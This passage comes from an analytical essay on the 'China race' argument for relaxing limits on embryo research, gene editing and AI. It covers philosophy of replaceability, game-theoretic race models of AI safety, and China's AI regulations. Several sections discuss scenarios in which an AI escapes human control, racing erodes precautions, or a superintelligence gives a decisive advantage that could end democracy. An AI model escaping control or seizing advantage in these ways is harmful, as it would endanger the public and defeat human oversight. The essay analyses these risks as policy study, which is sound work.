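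These details spread less widely than the headline. VICE told its readers that China had a state-endorsed genetic engineering project, although Miller explained in the same interview that choosing among a couple's own embryos is not genetic engineering. Hsu called the magazine's version "nuts". By late March 2013, Edge's *"Chinese Eugenics" Goes Viral* (2013) listed Slate, BBC Future and the American Conservative among the publications that had picked up the essay. Slate's article was a rebuttal, and WBUR's *genius babies* (2013) quoted its flat statement that China was not "engineering" babies. A student editorial in The Baylor Lariat (2013) went further than Miller and asked what would happen if the technology reached North Korea. In *Those genius Chinese babies*, the science blogger Razib Khan (2013) complained that any public mention of the project "blows up into extreme hyperbole", even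 though Hsu himself was often much more modest.

Zhao had promised in February 2013 that the data would be ready in three months, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Scientists, "Genius Genes," and the Future of Genomics*, published a year later. No list of genius genes followed. BGI had bought a competitor of Illumina, the American firm that made BGI's sequencing machines. The two companies fell out, and BGI began building its own machines and set aside the intelligence project. Robert Plomin of King's College London, who had worked with BGI on the project, also co-wrote a separate study, Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015), *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*. It compared people of extremely high intelligence with the general population and found no single protein-altering variant that reliably set them apart. The Harvard geneticist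 George Church told the Petrie-Flom Center that studies of this kind "tended to come up with very little". Researchers later found many variants with tiny effects, but in much larger samples of ordinary people, many of them from a British database.

Writers continued to cite the project after it ended. UnHerd (2018) cited BGI's research on intelligence to support the futility version of the argument, saying the incentives are so strong that "we can't stop this sort of genetic engineering". Bill Drexel's 2025 essay in The New Atlantis presented the project as a clear sign of China's ambitions but did not mention its outcome. Drexel has better evidence than the project. BGI's president told the New Yorker in 2014 that the West follows all its rules and somebody needs "to blow it up", and in 2021 Reuters found that the company had developed its prenatal test with the Chinese army. Both are reasons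 to think that BGI's leaders would select embryos for intelligence if they could. However, the two companies that Drexel says sell advanced embryo screening, Orchid and Heliospect, are American.

### Editing embryos and the "genetic arms race"

Huang Junjiu and his colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first experiment in editing human embryos in April 2015. They were trying to repair the gene behind beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. To avoid a birth, they used 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies because two sperm had fertilised each egg. Of these, 71 survived and the team tested 54. CRISPR had cut the right gene in 28 of those tested, but only four carried the repair they had designed. The researchers also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA and concluded that the method was far from ready for patients.

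Chinese scientists were the first to edit human embryos, but their technique mostly failed. In 2017 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon reported much better results in embryos that could have developed normally, though other scientists disputed how many the group had repaired. Even so, an American team had caught up within about two years despite the ban on federal funding for embryo research. This suggests that the ban delayed American research less than one might expect and that being first did not give China a lasting lead.

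Later commentators were more interested in what such experiments might lead to. G. Owen Schaefer, a bioethicist writing in The Conversation in 2016, predicted that genetic enhancement was more likely to emerge in China than in the West. He cited China's public funding, its seemingly more favourable attitudes, and its use of guidelines to restrict the work where most Western countries had statutes. He also thought Chinese officials had less need to follow public opinion, and he doubted that international pressure would have much effect.

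That last doubt concerns the persistence premise, which has been tested once. After an international outcry over He Jiankui's gene-edited twins, China sent him to prison. This doesn't prove that the outcry caused the sentence, but it is some evidence against the view that the Chinese government is indifferent to foreign opinion.

Schaefer argued that someone who thinks enhancement is wrong should worry about China's progress, while someone who thinks it is good should welcome it, partly because Chinese competition would push Western governments to relax their rules. He did not conclude that the West should drop its limits. In the second case, the China-race argument becomes a prediction that Western rules will loosen, and its force as a justification for loosening them depends on whether enhancement is worth having.

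The phrase "genetic arms race" comes from Metzl, who imagines a leader with three options. The leader can accept the consequences of a ban and hope that enhancement turns out to be more dangerous than its supporters think, give in after a referendum, or try to stop everyone else through persuasion, then sanctions and possibly force. Metzl asks whether the United States and China, which are already threatening each other over a few reefs in the South China Sea, would fight over the future of the species.

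He is pessimistic about a treaty because governments have failed to agree on an enforceable one for climate change, and because competition has driven evolution for nearly four billion years. The climate comparison is reasonable. The evolution argument is flawed because countries were competing just as hard whenever they did agree to limit something.

Metzl also argues that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce, because a country that wanted to keep edited genes out would have to test everyone who crossed its border and give pregnancy tests to women arriving from abroad. Keeping the population entirely free of edited genes would require that, but a government that only wants to stop its own clinics from performing an unsafe procedure has to inspect those clinics, which it already does.

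Noah Smith made the leadership version of the argument in Bloomberg Opinion's *The World Needs the U.S. to Lead on Genetic Engineering*, written just after He Jiankui's announcement. Smith told readers not to fear a race to breed geniuses, because thousands of genes each have a minuscule influence on intelligence and nobody could safely change that many. He instead expected economic gains from reducing anxiety and depression, and a huge consumer market with patents worth many billions of dollars. If America held back, he wrote, "these riches will flow to China". He also feared that China might use the technology for social control, and thought America could show the world a freer use of it.

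Smith states the cost and stakes premises clearly. But he wanted American research to proceed under strict safety and privacy controls, which he thought would help American companies win in the long run because people would trust their products. On that view, some limits are an advantage in the race. A critic at Patheos objected that Smith conceded the practice might be unethical and still wanted America to lead in it. The objection has some merit, although Smith could answer that he was choosing the lesser of two evils.

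Drexel's 2025 essay adds AI to the argument. He expects AI to work out how huge numbers of genes act together, as language models have worked out human languages. He combines this with in vitro gametogenesis, a technique for making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells such as skin cells. The technique has produced healthy mice, and if it worked in people, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos. He argues that China has an advantage because it collects genetic data on a scale that Western privacy laws do not allow. American limits on chip exports do little to reduce that advantage, since genetic models need less computing power than the largest AI systems.

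He also points to a 2019 Chinese experiment in which scientists put a human gene related to brain development into monkeys. Six of the eleven monkeys died or were put down, and the researchers found better cognitive performance in the rest. This is good evidence that some Chinese laboratories will do work that Western ones avoid. But Drexel proposes that the United States lead in setting international norms, perhaps modelled on a State Department declaration about military AI. Neither he nor Metzl asks Congress to lift any limit. This makes the embryo literature rather different from the AI lobbying, where people who invoked China nearly always wanted a particular rule removed.

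### The start-ups and the congressional ban

The FDA ban that Cohen and Adashi attacked dates from December 2015, eight months after Huang's paper. Congress added it as a rider to the law that funds the agency and has renewed it every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee put it back within weeks. He Jiankui's twins had been born by then, so members of Congress kept the ban knowing that a Chinese scientist had gone ahead.

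The same rider blocks a treatment in which doctors replace the faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that produce energy) in a woman's egg with healthy ones from a donor. Britain legalised this treatment in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight healthy births in 2025. The American limit hurt families with mitochondrial disease, and the country that moved ahead was an ally.

In the summer of 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company that would try to make babies from edited embryos. She called it Manhattan Project, after the American effort to build the atomic bomb before Germany did. Tie told NPR (2025) that the name reflected the scale of the company's mission "to end genetic disease", though it would also suit a race argument. She said she wanted to do the work openly and with good intentions. Some observers told NPR that the rules might change because the Trump administration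 favoured deregulation and supported IVF.

The company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what Tie described as a conflict between its founders, according to Undark (2026). She started another, Origin Genomics, in New York. Origin aims to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). A competitor, Preventive, has looked for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it aims to prevent severe disease and that its research is still preclinical, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics. Preventive's backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Armstrong has also publicly cited the number of people who live with genetic disease to argue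 for this research.

In these statements, founders and funders cite the needs of patients and would-be parents rather than competition with China. They may believe in their medical case, which needs none of the four premises. They also have a practical reason to avoid the comparison. The best-known Chinese work in the field is the experiment that put He in prison, and a company that wants to look responsible gains little by promising to catch up with it. Their critics don't focus on China either. Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* objects to Tie's "pursuit of embryo editing for profit".

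Preventive's search for a site is still some evidence for the futility version of the argument. A ban in one country can send a company to another, and a child born after treatment in Abu Dhabi can grow up in California. But none of this depends on China, and hosting such work gives the United Arab Emirates little power over the United States.

### The 14-day rule

Britain wrote the 14-day rule into law in 1990. The limit falls at about the time the embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where its head and tail will be. Nobody could then keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for close to two weeks, so the rule hardly restricted research for its first 25 years. That changed about ten years ago, when scientists learned to grow embryos up to the limit.

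The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its guidance in 2021, and some researchers then proposed a limit of 28 days. They chose 28 days because the weeks between day 14 and day 28 are a "black box", while after day 28 scientists can study tissue donated after a miscarriage or an abortion. *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research* (Marsden, 2026) recounts that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates the work in Britain, recommended a longer limit in 2024. Other European bodies have made similar proposals.

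In December 2026, after an 18-month review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a 30-day limit. The two days beyond day 28 would give researchers a better chance of seeing the neural tube close, the step that begins the brain and spinal cord. Each project would have to justify its own time limit, which the regulator would enforce as a condition of the licence. The Council also considered 56 days, when most of the main organs have formed, but found less public support for it, according to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper.

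The Council bases its case on health, hoping for more successful IVF, fewer miscarriages and a better understanding of conditions that begin in the womb. Norah Fogarty of King's College London gave similar reasons for supporting it in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. British scientists could warn, as Cohen and Adashi did in America, that the country will fall behind if it keeps the present limit, but they would have to name a country that it would fall behind. The 14-day limit became standard in most places that allow the research, and China has one too. If Britain moves to 30 days, other countries may fear falling behind it.

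So the debate barely addresses the persistence, durability and stakes premises. It does involve cost, in the ordinary sense that the rule now stops experiments that scientists want to do. Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, doubts that even this loss is large. She recalls that scientists once promised that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, and argues that the public is now relying on similar promises from the people who stand to gain most. Her scepticism would apply equally to a promise of national advantage.

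### Why the argument works differently for embryos

Most supporters of AI limits worry about what AI might do, so a limit that only moved the danger to China would lose much of its purpose. But many opponents of embryo research object to the act itself. The Christian Institute's *Push to extend embryo experimentation limit is a moral outrage* is an example from the British debate. People who believe it is wrong to grow a human embryo for experiments would find it just as wrong if a laboratory in Guangzhou were also doing it.

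许 reports that the bioethicist Ben Hurlbut made a related point about the Nuffield proposal. Hurlbut said that longer experiments would very probably produce discoveries, but that this doesn't justify abandoning an ethical boundary. Scientists may not destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain, even if the person agrees and the knowledge would be valuable. A rival's willingness to do it would presumably not change the rule. The stakes premise requires weighing a moral wrong against a loss of national power, which some people refuse to do.

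The race argument is at least relevant to others who object to embryo editing because it is unsafe, since they can weigh the risks. A second difficulty is that any advantage would arrive slowly. Suppose that every child born in China from 2030 gained five IQ points, which is far beyond anything now possible, and that the United States waited until 2035 to do the same. The first of the Chinese children would start work around 2050. Working lives last about 45 years, so the American workforce would have five fewer enhanced year-groups out of 45, and its average IQ would trail by a little over half a point. The gap would last for most of the second half of the century, which supports the durability premise, but it would be small. In AI, Amodei worries about a lead of months, whereas a government that saw a rival enhancing its children would have two decades to consider its response.

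Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that averages understate the effect. If IQ follows its usual bell curve, raising the average by five points nearly triples the number of people above 145, and a country's best scientists and engineers may matter more to its power than its typical worker. Miller told VICE that even five points would make a huge difference to patents and innovation. A country that abstained permanently while a rival enhanced every generation could fall seriously behind. Techniques like in vitro gametogenesis might also make the gain per child much larger than five points. These are stronger reasons to keep watching the science, and to reconsider a ban if selection or editing begins to work on that scale, than to lift a ban now.

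Medical leadership could matter sooner, because companies can sell a treatment as soon as regulators approve it. Smith's patents and clinics would bring in money within years, and the country that hosted them would attract scientists and have more influence over international standards. But medical leads have not always lasted. British doctors delivered the first IVF baby in 1978, Australian and American teams followed in 1980 and 1981, and clinics worldwide now offer the procedure. Britain gained prestige and did much good, but it did not become noticeably more powerful.

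## What logic and race models show

The futility version of the China-race argument applies a familiar excuse, "if we don't do it, someone else will," to whole countries. Philosophers have mostly discussed individuals who use it, such as a scientist who justifies taking a job designing weapons by saying that the next applicant would have designed them just as well.

### When "someone else will" excuses an act

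The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) noted in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that few people take such excuses very seriously in particular cases. But he found this one very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. If the weapons will exist either way, the scientist saves nobody by refusing the job. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes the general problem that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can condemn an act only when it makes a difference.

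Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In the Baked Bean Bandits, an example listed in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager, so nobody can notice what any single bandit took, but the villagers go just as hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each missing bean counts as a hundredth of a lunch. Defenders of the China-race argument can use this principle too. A rule that delays a laboratory by a week won't end America's lead, but fifty such rules might, so supporters of each rule can't dismiss its week of delay as harmless.

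Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discussed a case closer to replacement, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. If American and Chinese companies each released an AI that escaped control, and either AI would have caused the same catastrophe, neither company could excuse itself by pointing to the other. This reply helps to assign blame but is less useful for deciding what to do, since neither shooter could have saved the man by not firing.

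Fairness is another reason to refuse. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains that it can be unfair not to do your part even when doing it changes nothing. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* applies a stricter test to countries, arguing that if Britain sells arms, it needs a better justification than the claim that other countries would sell them instead.

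The excuse that someone else would do it anyway has some merit. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, holds that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. But replaceability lessens the harm an act does only to the extent that the substitute would do the same thing as soon and as dangerously. A weapons scientist with hundreds of rivals for the job is almost fully replaceable, but the United States is not, because few countries can build frontier models and China learns from American discoveries. *If not me, then who?* (2024), published in *Cognition*, proposed that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. By that standard, the leading country bears more responsibility than the others.

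Replaceability also reduces the credit for doing good. *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants* (2017) considers lawyers who know that someone equally able would take the case if they refused it. It concludes that they act wrongly in defending people who deserve punishment, even if the benefits of a defence outweigh its harms. Similarly, if China will develop a treatment anyway, an American laboratory that crosses an ethical line to develop it first benefits patients only by making the treatment available sooner.

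An economic experiment, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), found that participants didn't use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish choice as immoral, but were more inclined to use it when no norm existed. This may help explain why the excuse is more common in arguments about AI than among companies that want to edit embryos.

### Two conditions

A rival that would do the same thing later, or less well, is only a partial replacement. For a limit on research, the first thing to work out is whether the rival would come first. Let L be the home country's lead and d the delay that the limit causes. Let s be the time that the rival also loses, because it can't copy discoveries that the leader hasn't yet made. The limit costs the home country first place only if

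d − s > L

If the rival only copies, s is nearly as large as d, and the leader can slow down a lot without losing its lead, but s is zero if the rival invents everything itself.

The second condition compares expected harms. Holding back raises the chance that the rival leads, while racing raises the chance of a disaster caused by haste. Racing is better only if the first increase, multiplied by the loss from the rival leading, exceeds the second, multiplied by the loss from disaster.

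All the numbers in this example are invented. America leads China by nine months. A testing regime would delay American companies by twelve months and Chinese ones by four, so d − s is eight and America stays one month ahead. These estimates could easily be wrong, so the example assumes that the regime raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 30%. It also lowers the chance of an AI disaster from 8% to 3%. If a Chinese lead counts as a loss of 100 and a disaster as a loss of 1,000, the regime adds an expected loss of 20 (0.20 × 100) from a Chinese lead and removes one of 50 (0.05 × 1,000) from a disaster, so it is better than racing. Each of the changes below would, alone, make racing the better choice.

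| Change to the example | Loss that racing avoids | Loss that racing adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | Limit |
| The limit lowers the chance of disaster by 1 point instead of 5 | 20 | 10 | Race |
| Disaster is 3 times as bad as a Chinese lead instead of 10 | 20 | 15 | Race |
| China copies nothing, so the limit raises its chance of leading by 60 points | 60 | 50 | Race |

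The example so far assumes that the limit makes AI safer whoever leads, which Amodei doubts. If a Chinese lead always carries the 8% risk, the limit in the original example lowers the chance of disaster by only 3.5 percentage points. The limit still wins, by 35 to 20. But if China also copies nothing, the reduction shrinks to 1.5 points, and racing wins by 60 to 15. So a limit that is worth having when China follows closely behind American discoveries can be a bad idea when China makes its own.

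Researchers can estimate L, d and, less easily, s. The losses are harder to agree on. Andreessen would assign a larger loss to Chinese dominance than to any disaster, and the limit would then be the worse choice in every row of the table.

### How rivals drive each other's safety down

How much haste is worthwhile for one country depends on what the other side does, which the example leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, and later work often starts from it.

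In one race model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

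Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth the safety level times e. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, which matters in the one case in n that it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when every team's safety level is

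μ ÷ (n × e)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such rivals, the risk rises to 80%. With two rivals and half the enmity (e = 0.5), the risk falls to zero.

Teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two bitter rivals and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Adding teams raises the risk in most versions of the model. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot,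 because the winner of a crowded race is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that gambled.

In this model, enmity corresponds to the stakes premise. The worse a rival's victory looks, the more danger each side accepts. The model also partly supports Amodei's plan to lengthen the lead and use it for safety. When both teams have full information, the leading team's safety level equals its capability lead over the second team divided by enmity, e. When e = 1, the team can use its whole lead for safety but no more, much as in the first condition above. When enmity is lower, its safety level can exceed its lead, because the second team would rather lose to a careful rival than take large risks to win. A policy that lengthens the lead but increases enmity, as chip controls might, could leave safety no higher than before.

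### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no way to stop racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether countries should race at all to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They borrow two assumptions from people who want America to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, first because it could start a war.

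A government that expected its rival to become able to disarm it would have reason to attack first, perhaps by hacking or bombing data centres. America could escape this danger if China hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing either. America could try to hide the project, but the buildings and electricity use would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that America had no time to spare for safety. Better security would keep Chinese spies from shrinking America's lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

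Katzke and Futerman then consider what happens if America wins without a war. Only very rapid improvement in AI would produce a decisive advantage, since rivals could match gradual progress. But that speed would also leave the least time to work out how to control the AI. If the Americans did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, and could destroy the democracy they had set out to defend.

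This is a serious problem for Leopold Aschenbrenner, who accepts something close to both assumptions. It is much less of a problem for David Sacks, who wants the world to run on American technology, because a country is very unlikely to start a nuclear war over market share. Someone could also avoid the problem by believing that the advantage is large enough to be worth winning but too small to provoke an attack.

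Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less sure about the danger of war. They think governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. An attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

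### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think an AI agreement is hopeless often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Both sides would therefore have a reason to cheat on an agreement, so it would need penalties severe enough to make cheating unprofitable.

In a stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma or a coordination game, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who go after rabbits if they doubt their partners will stay. In this kind of game, an agreement needs assurance more than punishment, because each side wants to keep its promise as long as it believes the other is keeping its own.

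In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets A, the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. At equal pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. If the gain is greater than the loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if the loss is greater, they are in a stag hunt. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.25 for x, the gain is 20, so a voluntary agreement is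 possible if c is more than 20.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the chance of disaster to separate a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because a country considering whether to break a mutual pause has no rival to lose to.

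But fear of losing still affects how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose, in the post's model, that the chance of disaster is 20% and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71%. Someone who greatly fears China can therefore support an agreement but will reasonably insist on better inspections.

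Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about inspections. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in nine. That threshold depends on the value of mutual restraint, which the model can't establish. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold rises to one in two.

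Aschenbrenner and a writer named Hunter Ash, both quoted at length in the same LessWrong post, make the opposing case. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build bombs without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. In Ash's view, a country that discovers too late that its rival has cheated cannot retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, so any agreement would be unstable. Their objection makes early detection essential. Today's huge data centres are easy to see, but Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if companies could spread training across many sites or needed far less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement might delay it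 for years but not permanently.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country can be ahead. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. When the countries are level, the winner gets everything and small differences in capability matter a lot, the paper's formulas imply that both countries race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above that, each should pause even if the other races.

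When one country is well ahead, the model has a region that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the leader does best to pause and the follower does best to race. If America is the leader, the persistence premise is true because China would go on, but America should still pause because its lead makes winning likely even at the slower pace. This result depends on the generous assumption that a pause removes all risk from the pausing country's own AI and still lets that country win, so a pause in the model is closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to a halt.

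All these models of AI assume that disaster harms both countries, but many of the harms from a botched embryo experiment would fall on the country that allowed it. If c in the RAND model falls only on the country that accelerates, the game is no longer a stag hunt. Each country should accelerate if the gain exceeds c, and otherwise shouldn't, whatever its rival does. A country that thinks hasty embryo editing isn't worth the harm to its own children can therefore be careful without first getting a treaty with China.

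Abraham and colleagues also extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI might arrive. Countries can then punish cheating by accelerating in later rounds, and cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the steady pace brings large benefits in the meantime. This suggests that an agreement will be harder to reach later, when either side might win before the other can respond. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

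None of these results can establish which game the United States and China are in, because each follows from payoffs that the modellers chose. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, but views plainly differ even within the United States. If a president thinks AI disaster is a hoax, he will treat c as close to zero and act as if he were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if scientists are right that he isn't. Roussel and colleagues also note that treating a country as a single player leaves out elections, which reward leaders for short-term results.

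### Races without a finish line

Most of the models above end when somebody wins. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors and companies got rich, but every developed country now has all three, and he thinks the balance of power hardly changed. He treats the atomic bomb as an exception, because no country can have a slightly worse bomb that destroys half a city. He expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where the inventors' rivals had somewhat worse planes. His examples leave out steam power and factories, where Britain's early lead helped make it the dominant power for much of the nineteenth century.

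Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that racing ahead can help the rival catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries and companies have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced machines for printing chips. But those leads rest on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI discoveries are easier to copy.

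The best reply is that AI that improves AI could turn a short lead into a lasting one. Suppose two countries follow the same path three months apart. If AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 19% better. If it doubles every month, they are eight times better, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times better. The lead is three months in each case, but only the last might let the leader overpower its rival before the rival catches up. In 2023 Alexander was sceptical of such rapid improvement because compute limited progress. AI has since begun to help build its successors, so the reply is now stronger.

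The argument must also explain how a short lead would become a lasting one. A follower on the same path reaches the same point three months later, unless the leader uses those months to stop it or keeps growing faster because it has more compute. Arbel and Tokson expect returns to diminish and the bottlenecks to be hardware and electricity, of which China is adding far more. They also point out that permanently stopping a rival would mean conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. People whose argument relies on stopping a rival permanently should say so.

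Faster self-improvement also makes disaster more likely, because people have less time to find and fix faults between generations of AI. In the second condition, faster self-improvement therefore increases both the loss from a Chinese lead and the added chance of disaster from haste. Alexander complains that many people "want to have it both ways", treating AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises safety and as a decisive race when someone proposes a delay. The complaint applies to Trump, who dismissed the danger but not the race, though not to Amodei, who expects AI to improve itself and wants to slow that down.

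## What China's own rules and conduct show

Race models rest on assumptions about how a rival will behave. China's record is better evidence, but any one part of it can mislead. A strict law doesn't show that officials enforce it, and a government whose spokesman rejects an American proposal to slow down might still sign a fairer one. Testing the persistence premise therefore requires looking at China's rules, how it enforces them, what it says it intends and, as far as anyone can tell, what it would do under an agreement that both sides could verify.

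### Binding rules on AI

China has issued more than half a dozen binding national rules on AI since 2021, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. The first rules covered the algorithms that choose what people see online, and the next covered deepfakes. The most important, issued in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT, covers generative AI that companies offer to the public.

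Under the 2023 rule, a company must register its model with the government and test it before release. Testers ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from inciting people to subvert the state to age discrimination, and at least 90% of the answers must be "correct". Companies must also screen their training data in a similar way.

Some companies at first waited several months for permission to release their models, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. The government accepted these delays even though China's best models were already far behind American ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China never lets a rule slow it down. Sheehan adds that Chinese companies then largely caught up, which is relevant to the cost premise. He attributes this to China's researchers and engineers and to how regulators worked, not to the rules themselves.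 The regulators wrote narrow rules, revised them often and learned the technology by meeting companies regularly.

Later rules require companies to label AI-generated content, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that officials stepped up enforcement this year. A new regulation on AI companions bans virtual romantic partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. Regulators softened several other requirements before finalizing it, according to the newsletter post *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China's highest court has also been lenient. Under its guidance, a company that provides generative software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, though it owes more care when the software is more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

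### Content and capability

A sceptic can accept all of this and still defend the persistence premise, because the premise is about frontier research and the 2023 rule mainly governs what the public can read. A chatbot could give the approved answer to every political question and still help someone break into a power grid. China's government would want to censor chatbots even if it were racing as fast as it could, so censorship is poor evidence that it would hold back for the sake of safety.

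Other facts support the sceptic. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that China imposes only "modest requirements on foundation models", the large general models on which companies build their products. She adds that Chinese officials treated the safety of these models as a distant problem while the models lagged. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of AGI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

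Voluntary promises have not achieved much either. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. None of the Chinese companies that signed had kept that promise, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and DeepSeek was missing from the second round of a separate set of Chinese commitments. The article also calls compliance patchy worldwide, so the problem lies at least as much with voluntary promises as with Chinese companies.

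This began to change in 2026, as Chinese models approached the frontier and Anthropic's Mythos showed how good AI had become at hacking. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities started building a safety benchmark for large models in July, partly because of ordinary concerns such as data leaks and false answers. Beijing was also considering export controls on its own AI models, according to a Reuters report discussed in FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). A Chinese standards body published a 90-page report on AI agents that identified 11 kinds of threat and proposed eight new standards.

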